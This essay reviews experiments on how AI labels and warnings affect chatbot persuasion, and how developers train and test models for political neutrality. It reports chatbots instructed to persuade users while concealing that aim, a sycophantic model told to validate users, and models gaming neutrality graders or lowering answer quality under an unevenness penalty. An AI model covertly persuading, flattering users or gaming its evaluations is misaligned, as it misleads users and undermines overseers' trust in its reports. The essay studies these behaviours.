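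Of the readers who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the label gave many readers information they would not otherwise have had. Older readers may be an exception, because text labeled as AI-written persuaded them about 3 points less than text labeled as human-written. But age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues checked, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and described the AI as an expert in the label.

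Labeling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and the words "The conversation partner you are about to talk to is an AI chatbot", and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it.

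Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. They had set that threshold at 3.7 points in advance. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the threshold.

These participants learned almost nothing new from the label. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of people in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group incorrectly remembered seeing a label.

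### Telling people that it wants to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same card with the added sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the policy the chatbot would promote, disclosed that it had been instructed to conceal its aim, and reproduced the main part of its instructions. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The difference cannot be due to the chatbot itself, because its software had no information about which card a participant had seen.

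People who saw the longer card rated the chatbot as more manipulative, looked harder for flaws in its arguments, and felt 5 points colder toward it on a 100-point scale. They did not become measurably angrier, but they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. These results roughly match what persuasion knowledge theory predicts when people recognize an attempt to influence them.

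All three groups knew that the chatbot spoke for "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the control group had some reason to expect a one-sided case. The explicit statement still halved the effect. People may have reacted to the chatbot's aim, to its methods or to the instruction to keep the aim secret, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers also chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive in earlier work, so the 13-point shift is larger than one would expect on an average issue.

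### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has required the simpler of these two disclosures since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also say that an AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested resemble such text.

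Article 50 does not require a company to reveal a political lean or an instruction to persuade. The European Commission said in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) that the rules would help people recognize AI, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". The label may well keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, but the British experiment gives little reason to think that it protects them from persuasion once they are in a conversation.

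Labels can matter more when people treat what they see as a record of real events. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced people's belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An image is partly evidence that something happened, and the label removes that evidence. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how strong the argument is, which may be why the label made no difference to Gallegos and colleagues' readers.

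Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to be labeled as such and to name their sponsors but does not cover chatbots. A duty to disclose intent would depend on companies reporting honestly, but the company behind a chatbot like the hidden persuader in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* would have every reason to omit its instruction to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

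### Telling people that it favours the other party

Americans are more likely to hear a politician call a chatbot biased than to see a label saying so. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such an accusation affects a chatbot's ability to persuade. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to persuade people of the economists' view without making up evidence.

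Before the conversation, the researchers warned some participants that ChatGPT leaned toward the opposing party. Republicans read that models like ChatGPT learn from "significant amounts of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources, and progressive websites", which could lead to "subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read a matching text about cable news, X and conservative websites. A stronger version of the warning added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

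Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. Without a warning, agreement fell by 1.20 points during the conversation. After the heavier warning it fell by 0.86 points:

loss of persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The estimates are fairly rough, and their intervals overlap (16 to 40% for the heavier warning and 9 to 35% for the lighter one), so the facts about Altman may have added nothing. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% of those given the heavier warning dropped it entirely, compared with 34.4% of those given no warning.

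People who read the heavier version of the warning wrote more and argued more, according to an AI judge that compared pairs of transcripts, and they were not clearly more dismissive. Their trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information fell slightly (d = −0.10), and they became less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). Republicans and Democrats did not react in reliably different ways, although without a warning Republicans were more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

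In this experiment the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so participants who resisted it out of distrust ended up further from what economists believe. Some of the six beliefs mix facts with values, such as the view that the federal government should balance its budget as a household does, and resisting a correction to that one is not clearly wrong. But whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a factual question, and a voter who dismisses the answer as partisan is worse informed.

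The warning also worked regardless of what the chatbot said. Republicans and Democrats read opposite claims about the same model, which then had the same instructions for both groups. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about Altman, so even accurate facts can make each party believe that the same company is against it. They did not include a biased version of the chatbot, so they could not test whether the warning helps people resist one.

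DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. If participants had corrected for the supposed lean, they would have found ChatGPT more convincing when it argued against that lean, for instance by opposing rent control in conversations with Republicans. Instead, they seem to have discounted everything the chatbot said, though this evidence is only suggestive because the subgroups were small.

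Another group read a notice about bias that named no party. It offered as much reassurance as warning, saying that companies work to reduce bias, that "no system can be perfectly neutral on all topics", and that people should treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, although the data do not rule out a reduction of up to about a sixth.

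### A general warning about manipulation

A sharper warning worked without mentioning a political party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information. They warned that the models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may be selective, "emphasizing one side of an issue". They did not tell participants that the chatbot they were about to use had such instructions.

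In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which argued against their view unless they were near the middle of the scale. A warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the effect by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero. For participants who were also told which side the chatbot would take, the reduction was almost the same, at 3.50 points.

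Orchinik and Rand combine the experiments and estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with an interval of 36.8 to 59.5%. That percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which the chatbots moved unwarned people on average. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, so although warnings clearly reduced persuasion, the estimate of about half depends on the method.

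People who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might not want to admit that it changed their minds, so the warning could change the opinions they report without changing what they think. The first experiment partly addresses this problem because one of its five measures asked participants to choose which of two organizations should receive $100. That choice is harder to explain as saving face, but it made up only a fifth of the score.

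Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which is not a reliable change. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people without lowering their trust in AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison report that their warning reduced trust. However, if trust ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, DiGiuseppe and Robison's interval corresponds to a drop of about 1 to 4 points. Orchinik and Rand's interval runs from a drop of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69, so a small loss of trust would fit both results.

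### Labels that lower trust but not influence

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives, such as one over excluding somebody, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw one that warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

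The plain AI banner again had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's competence (d = −0.11 each) and moral trust in it (d = −0.18 and −0.16). People who saw either warning also thought the chatbot was less objective and were less likely to say they would return to it. But the warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends.

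Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection, but the contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than that suggests. The longer warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as it reduced trust in the chatbot's competence. The effect on belief narrowly missed the threshold for reliability, and the effect on trust narrowly passed it. The researchers had also planned to conclude that a label did not help only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four comparisons between the two sycophancy warnings and the two measures of influence met that standard. The data therefore show that any benefit was small, but they do not rule one out.

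Although the conversations were personal, the result matters for politics because people may like a model that adapts to their opinions more than one that opposes them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju that also found that labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

A chatbot's stated national origin produced a similar pattern. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that a chatbot was either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Everyone talked with GPT-4o, which argued against their view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the conversation, people trusted the "Chinese" model less than the "American" one to be honest and well-meaning (d = −0.26) but thought it just as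 capable.

Participants moved about 10 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position, and its supposed nationality made no reliable difference. By the end, they also rated the two versions as about equally objective. An equivalence test ruled out differences in persuasion larger than 0.28 standard deviations, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavier warning had an effect of 0.22, and an effect of that size could have gone undetected in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This is especially true for surveillance, the one political topic, which only about half the participants discussed.

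### Why the results differ

The main results are:

| What people learned | Study | Change in trust | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the text | Gallegos and colleagues | Ratings of accuracy did not change | None detected |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Warmth did not change | None large enough to matter |
| The chatbot has instructions to change their opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 5 points colder out of 100 | About half as much |
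| The chatbot leans against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | d = −0.10 (AI chatbots in general) | 28% less |
| AI models can be prompted to manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | −0.83 points out of 100, not reliable (AI in general) | About 48% less |
| The chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | d = −0.11 for competence, −0.18 for moral trust | No reliable change |
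| The chatbot is Chinese, not American | Liu and colleagues | d = −0.26 for honesty and goodwill, none for competence | No reliable change |

Participants' prior knowledge explains only part of this pattern. Nearly all the British participants already knew they were talking with an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. But many readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study would not have guessed that an AI wrote the text they read, and the label still made no difference.

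The relevance of the information seems to matter more. The disclosures that reduced influence gave people reason to expect selective or slanted arguments, which guides readers to look for what the chatbot has left out. Learning that a model is Chinese or that a text came from an AI gives no such guidance. The introduction to "ZhengheAI" was also full of praise for the technology and did not mention bias. People's reactions to fact-checks they knew came from Grok suggest that a name can be enough if it already carries a political meaning.

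Warnings may also work only when people want to resist persuasion. Most participants in the two American studies of warnings heard arguments against their own opinions, and a warning gave them a respectable reason to keep those opinions. The sycophancy labels were much less welcome because they cast doubt on a chatbot that was taking people's side in a quarrel. Motivated reasoning would explain this difference, but it fits the British results less well. The chatbot there argued for a fixed policy even when participants already supported it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the effect of the disclosure depended on that support.

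Other differences between the studies make such explanations tentative. Participants in Orchinik and Rand's study read a paragraph, while those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study saw a line or two above a chat, which is easier to ignore. A fairer comparison would show both messages in the same format, with the same chatbot.

The studies also measured trust in different things. Trust fell in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, which asked about the particular chatbot. It fell little or not at all in the studies by Orchinik and Rand and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, which asked about AI in general. A person's view of AI in general rests on much more experience than one warning and one conversation, so participants may have come to distrust the chatbot that argued with them without changing that view much. In any case, the size of the drop in trust did not reliably predict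 how much influence fell.

### Better calibrated trust or only less of it

A disclosure improves calibration if it makes people resist bad answers more than good ones. Suppose a chatbot shifts people's views by 10 points whether its argument is sound or misleading. A disclosure that reduces both shifts to 7 points makes people believe the chatbot less, but doesn't help them tell when to believe it. A disclosure that reduces the shift to 9 points for the sound argument and 4 for the misleading one does improve calibration.

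None of these experiments tested warnings on both expert-backed and one-sided answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot gave corrections in line with expert opinion, and the warning made people resist them. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot gave one-sided arguments on questions where both sides have a reasonable case, so resistance there looks more like a benefit. The warnings, topics and chatbots all differed between the two studies, so the 28% loss in the first and the 48% loss in the second don't show that warnings work best where people need them. Orchinik and Rand call for work on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

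*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with this label even when they were true or a human had written them. A general warning that AI may be biased could similarly lead users to doubt accurate chatbot answers.

If Dale had read that the chatbot leaned left, he would have had good reason to look for an objection missing from its reply about background checks, and he would have found one. But the same warning might also have led him to reject another answer, which gave the correct figure for how many barred buyers the checks stop.

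Telling users that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them can help them decide which chatbots to trust, if the disclosure is true and appears only on chatbots with such instructions. Users would become warier of those chatbots and no warier of others, although they still could not tell sound arguments from weak ones within a conversation. A claim that a chatbot favours the other party doesn't help users distinguish between systems when anyone can make it about any model. A politician can use it to protect supporters from manipulation or to make them distrust a chatbot that states an unwelcome fact.

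Disclosure can mislead users if only some campaigns do it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research in which labels on some false news stories made the unlabelled false ones seem more believable. Similarly, if only honest campaigns disclosed their chatbots' instructions, users could take a missing label as a sign of neutrality. Disclosure would also hurt an honest campaign's reputation, even if everything its chatbot said was correct. The British participants judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly once they knew its intentions, which may discourage a health agency, for instance, from being open about a chatbot that promotes vaccination.

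### Beyond the first conversation

All the disclosure experiments measured opinions right after a single text or conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it. A permanent banner about political bias would also have little to do with most conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic figures showing that only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

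Familiarity with a chatbot may also weaken a warning's effect. In the eight-week study, people's trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. These participants were paid, and ordinary users might respond differently. A user who gets good recipes and travel plans from a chatbot for a month could easily forget a paragraph about its motives. The study had no group that received a warning, so we can't tell from it how long the effect would last. Its participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them somewhat more cautious than ordinary users.

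A warning's effect could also fade over time. If Hovland and Weiss's sleeper effect holds for chatbots, a warning that halves persuasion on the same day might reduce it much less by an election four weeks later.

Disclosure could have a larger effect in ordinary use if it makes people leave. Someone who sees the same card on a campaign's website can close the page before reading any arguments, whereas the British participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before continuing with the survey. Those who knew the chatbot's aim sent slightly more messages than the control group, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0.

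## Training models to be neutral

Unlike warnings, training can change a chatbot's answers. Some developers publish their rules for political neutrality and their scores on tests of it. The scores suggest that models can learn to treat left and right more alike, but they don't measure whether users trust those models more.

### From written rules to a changed model

Developers usually start with written rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. It intended the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec*, to guide the researchers and labellers who create training data. A rule affects a model only after someone turns it into training data, a reward or an instruction.

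One way to train a model to be neutral is to write example answers. A labeller might write equally thorough replies to questions about background checks from a supporter and an opponent.

Developers can train a model to be neutral by rewarding answers that fit a list of written traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes using this method, called "character training", on Claude. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic has trained models on traits like this since early 2024 and calls the process experimental.

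A developer can train a model to refuse political questions or add a filter that blocks them. Refusing is neutral only if the model refuses everyone equally. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. In Timoneda's own audit, Claude took a position on abortion far more often with strongly conservative users than with anyone else.

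A system prompt is the quickest way to make a model more neutral. Anthropic uses one in its Claude app to instruct the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms. It found that such instructions can make "a substantial difference" but are not foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these instructions and can configure the model to reflect their own views.

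| Method | What the developer does | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Describes how the model should behave | Not by themselves |
| Example answers | Trains the model on replies that follow the rules | Yes |
| Rewards | Trains the model toward answers that score well against the rules | Yes |
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline, or blocks the question with a filter | Only if trained |
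| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before each conversation | No |

### A mirrored pair of requests

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of background checks for every gun sale, and Dale asks for one against them. Ruth gets three paragraphs that cite two studies. Dale gets four bullet points, no studies and an opening warning that many experts disagree. Both replies could be accurate, but Anthropic's test would count the pair as uneven because they differ in depth and strength of evidence. The test separately records whether each reply acknowledges the other side, which only Dale's does, and whether the model refused, which it didn't.

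A developer could turn this comparison into a reward by subtracting a penalty for the gap between the two replies. Anthropic presents its pairs as a test, so the following formula is only an illustration. If a grader gives Ruth's essay 8 out of 10 and Dale's 4, then

reward = average score − λ × gap = 6 − 4λ

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the reward penalizes unevenness. At λ = 0.25, the pair of essays gets a reward of 5. Lowering Ruth's essay to Dale's standard would reduce the reward to 4, so training doesn't encourage it. At λ = 1, the original pair gets only 2, and lowering Ruth's essay to Dale's standard doubles the reward to 4. This change raises the reward whenever λ is above 0.5. Improving Dale's essay to an 8 would bring the reward to 8 at any λ, but the model first has to learn to write an essay that good. A developer who penalizes unevenness too heavily may therefore get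 a model that serves both sides equally badly.

The evidence can be stronger on one side of an issue. Accurate essays arguing each side would then look uneven, and a grader that required equal evidence in both would reward the model for exaggerating the weaker case.

### OpenAI's test and its rules

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has one neutral question, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side. For the topic of the Mexican border, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

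Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. This may be because the models had a left lean that liberal wording brought out, or because the liberal questions were more provocative.

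OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. The 5.75% share of Claude's American conversations that touch on politics comes from a sample of 250,000, described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If the same share applied to ChatGPT's answers, then

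0.01% / 5.75% = 0.17%

or about one political answer in 575. The estimate also depends on how high a score counts as a sign of bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, and the company doesn't say where it drew the line.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the rules for its models around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model should approach questions objectively but can take a side when a user asks it to, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). It should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI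 Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

The rules also include new guidance on using past chats and memories, which could lead ChatGPT to answer Ruth and Dale differently. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), an outside check of its voting advice with memory on and off, found an outright endorsement of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. Answers with memory on were structured differently, so people may get different answers even when ChatGPT endorses no one.

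### Anthropic's test

Anthropic used 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Anthropic reported these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handedness | Did the test include a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
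| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The scores don't isolate the effect of training. Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 without one, and acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. GPT-5 might have scored higher in ChatGPT.

The grader was also a Claude model, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. But graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each passed 90% of pairs, independently of the other, the expected agreement would be

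0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Observed agreement is better than that, but the graders still disagreed on 8% of pairs, and only three points separate the top four models. The test can therefore distinguish Llama from the others but gives little reason to rank Gemini above Claude.

The graders disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Dale could get a polite paragraph about how complex gun policy is instead of the essay he asked for, and a lenient grader would still rate the pair as fair.

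Grok's high score is compatible with the blind ratings from 2025, in which readers judged it the furthest left of the major models, because the two methods test different behaviour. Readers rated what a model said when nobody had specified a side, while most of Anthropic's pairs specify a side to argue or signal the user's politics. A model can write excellent essays for both Ruth and Dale and still favour background checks when a third person simply asks about them.

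Anthropic's newest even-handedness scores, reported in October 2026, are 99% for three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs or the grader behind that score. It ran 36 mirrored pairs on two of the models, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even 34 passes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 99%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's score.

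### Meta, Google and xAI

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a dispute. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with the previous model to under 2%. Anthropic tested six models and found that Llama 4 refused in 9% of cases and scored lowest on even-handedness. The companies used different prompts, so both may have reported their results correctly, but people who read only Meta's announcement would get a very different impression of the model from people who read only Anthropic's.

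Google's Gemini mostly avoided taking positions. When Brookings gave it two political quizzes, Gemini refused every question on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs or personal preferences.

Elon Musk promised to make xAI's Grok "politically neutral", as Andrew Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture*. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the "idiotic response", and the version he released the next day named low birth rates, according to Brookings. Both answers are contestable opinions, so the change brought Grok closer to its owner's politics without making it more neutral.

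### Refusals in the app, endorsements through the interface

A test before the November 2026 elections showed how much a model's neutrality can depend on the product around it. The design studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in each of 479 races and told them to give one name without hedging. It asked about each race three times, using the interfaces that the companies offer to software developers, and let both models search the web.

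*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says that GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates, but the split is still very large when they are included. By the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 of 1,437 attempts (75%), and Grok named a Republican in 952 (66%).

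The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI responded, correctly, that a test through the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Instructions or filters in the app may have caused the refusals, or the app may run a differently trained version of the model. Timoneda points out that companies disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step caused an answer. If the app's instructions or filters caused the refusals, that neutrality is limited to the app, and anyone who builds a voting guide on the same model will not get the refusals.

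Web search may also have mattered. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X in 41%. When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, according to 林, while GPT did so in only 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it's unclear whether losing the search results or seeing the party labels made Grok refuse. But OpenAI's bias test leaves out web search, so a model that passes it could still draw on one-sided sources.

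In Anthropic's sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Tests that force models to choose are therefore better evidence of what the models can be pushed to say than of what most voters read.

### What the companies' tests leave out

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a paper from Berkeley researchers, criticizes the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as proprietary and opaque, and Brookings makes a similar complaint. The complaint applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI released a few sample prompts and a shortened version of its grading instructions, while outsiders can rerun Anthropic's 2025 test because the company published the dataset and grading prompts. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an October 2025 article, objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults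 OpenAI tests for amount to a working definition, but they mostly concern how the model talks, and an answer could avoid all five and still contain false statements.

Hall mainly objects to the companies grading themselves. A model that picked up a political lean in training may not detect it in an answer, and his research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' judgements of slant often differ from the public's. Using a rival's model as a second grader only partly solves this, because both models may have learned from similar text. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust the companies' scores even if they are right.

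The tests also measure bias only along the American liberal-conservative axis. OpenAI reports early signs that the five faults it tests for apply in other regions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on current American politics. A model could score 99% on such a test and still favour one side in the debate over Catalan independence. Both companies also grade a single response to each prompt, but real users argue back, and a model that starts out balanced may give way after a few messages.

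Companies create another problem when they train a model against their own test. Timoneda describes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If a grader counts words like "however" as signs of balance, training can teach the model to add "however" without making a better case for the other side. Part of a rise from 95% to 99% would then come from the model learning what the grader rewards. Testing with new prompts and human readers would show how much of the gain is real.

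### The federal rules

The US government gave companies a financial reason to work on neutrality. The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and neutral. It forbids developers to build in partisan judgements on purpose unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that requires vendors to measure political bias, and it gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

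The order covers only what agencies buy, but the Berkeley researchers write that AI companies reacted by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. Fortune (2025) also links Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order can't be the only cause, since Anthropic had been training Claude on even-handed traits for more than a year before it. The contracts that agencies refuse or cancel will show how strictly they apply the rules, which can't be judged from vendors' test scores.

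There is a reasonable case for such rules. Agencies serve citizens of every party, and a government chatbot that favoured one party would use public money for partisan ends. A large buyer can also demand evidence that ordinary users cannot obtain. If the government published vendors' results in a common format, outside researchers could check them.

One side may regard the standard itself as partisan, since the order's examples of bias come from the left. Brookings warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative in the name of neutrality would undermine trust. Hall worries that without a definition of bias or a way to measure it, the policy could become government censorship.

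In AP-NORC's polls, members of each party trusted federal agencies more when their own president was in office. If voters came to believe that the president decides which chatbots are certified as neutral, their trust in those chatbots could shift in the same way, even if the answers stayed the same. A standard set by a body that both parties helped appoint would reduce this risk.

### Whether neutrality is possible

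Jillian Fisher led the experiment in which people divided a city budget with a biased model's help. At a 2025 machine-learning conference, she and a different group of colleagues argued that full political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. According to Brookings's summary, they reason that training text already contains biases, users bring political signals into the conversation, and a moderate position is itself a political position. For example, an answer that proposes a compromise on background checks takes a side against both Dale and someone who wants to ban private gun sales.

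In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, one of the Berkeley researchers, shows why some apparently neutral goals also fail. One of his examples is an AI trained to have no effect on people's beliefs, which would have to lie whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Fisher and colleagues propose partial remedies. A model can refuse some questions, set out all reasonable viewpoints, or label an answer that is not neutral. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusing leaves the user uninformed, and setting out all reasonable viewpoints requires someone to decide which ones are reasonable. But developers can make progress without a perfect standard. Giving Dale a proper essay instead of four bullet points makes the chatbot more even-handed, even if no one can define the exact midpoint of gun politics.

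People who put accuracy first object that neutrality is the wrong goal. For example, a model that reports the scientific consensus on climate change may break Anthropic's rule of sounding like neither side. Anthropic's other rules reduce the conflict by requiring factual accuracy and by asking for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but somebody still has to decide when a consensus exists. Stray replies that accuracy is not enough either, because a writer can mislead people using only true facts. The chatbot's first reply to Ruth and Dale was misleading in a similar way, because it gave only the case for background checks.

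Others fear false balance, in which a weak position seems more respectable because it is presented beside a strong one. Critics of the Fairness Doctrine, which required licensed American stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views from 1949 to 1987, said it gave fringe views equal time. Hall also notes a widespread belief that stations avoided controversial subjects to escape the obligation. A company that penalizes lopsided answers could likewise teach its model to avoid hard questions, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model.

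Some people would prefer openly partisan models that compete for users. Newspapers once worked that way. In 1870, Hall writes, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a tie to a party. Readers who know a model's lean can discount its answers accordingly, and competition keeps any one company's idea of neutrality from prevailing everywhere. Fisher and colleagues also treat a diversity of models as one way to approximate neutrality across the market.

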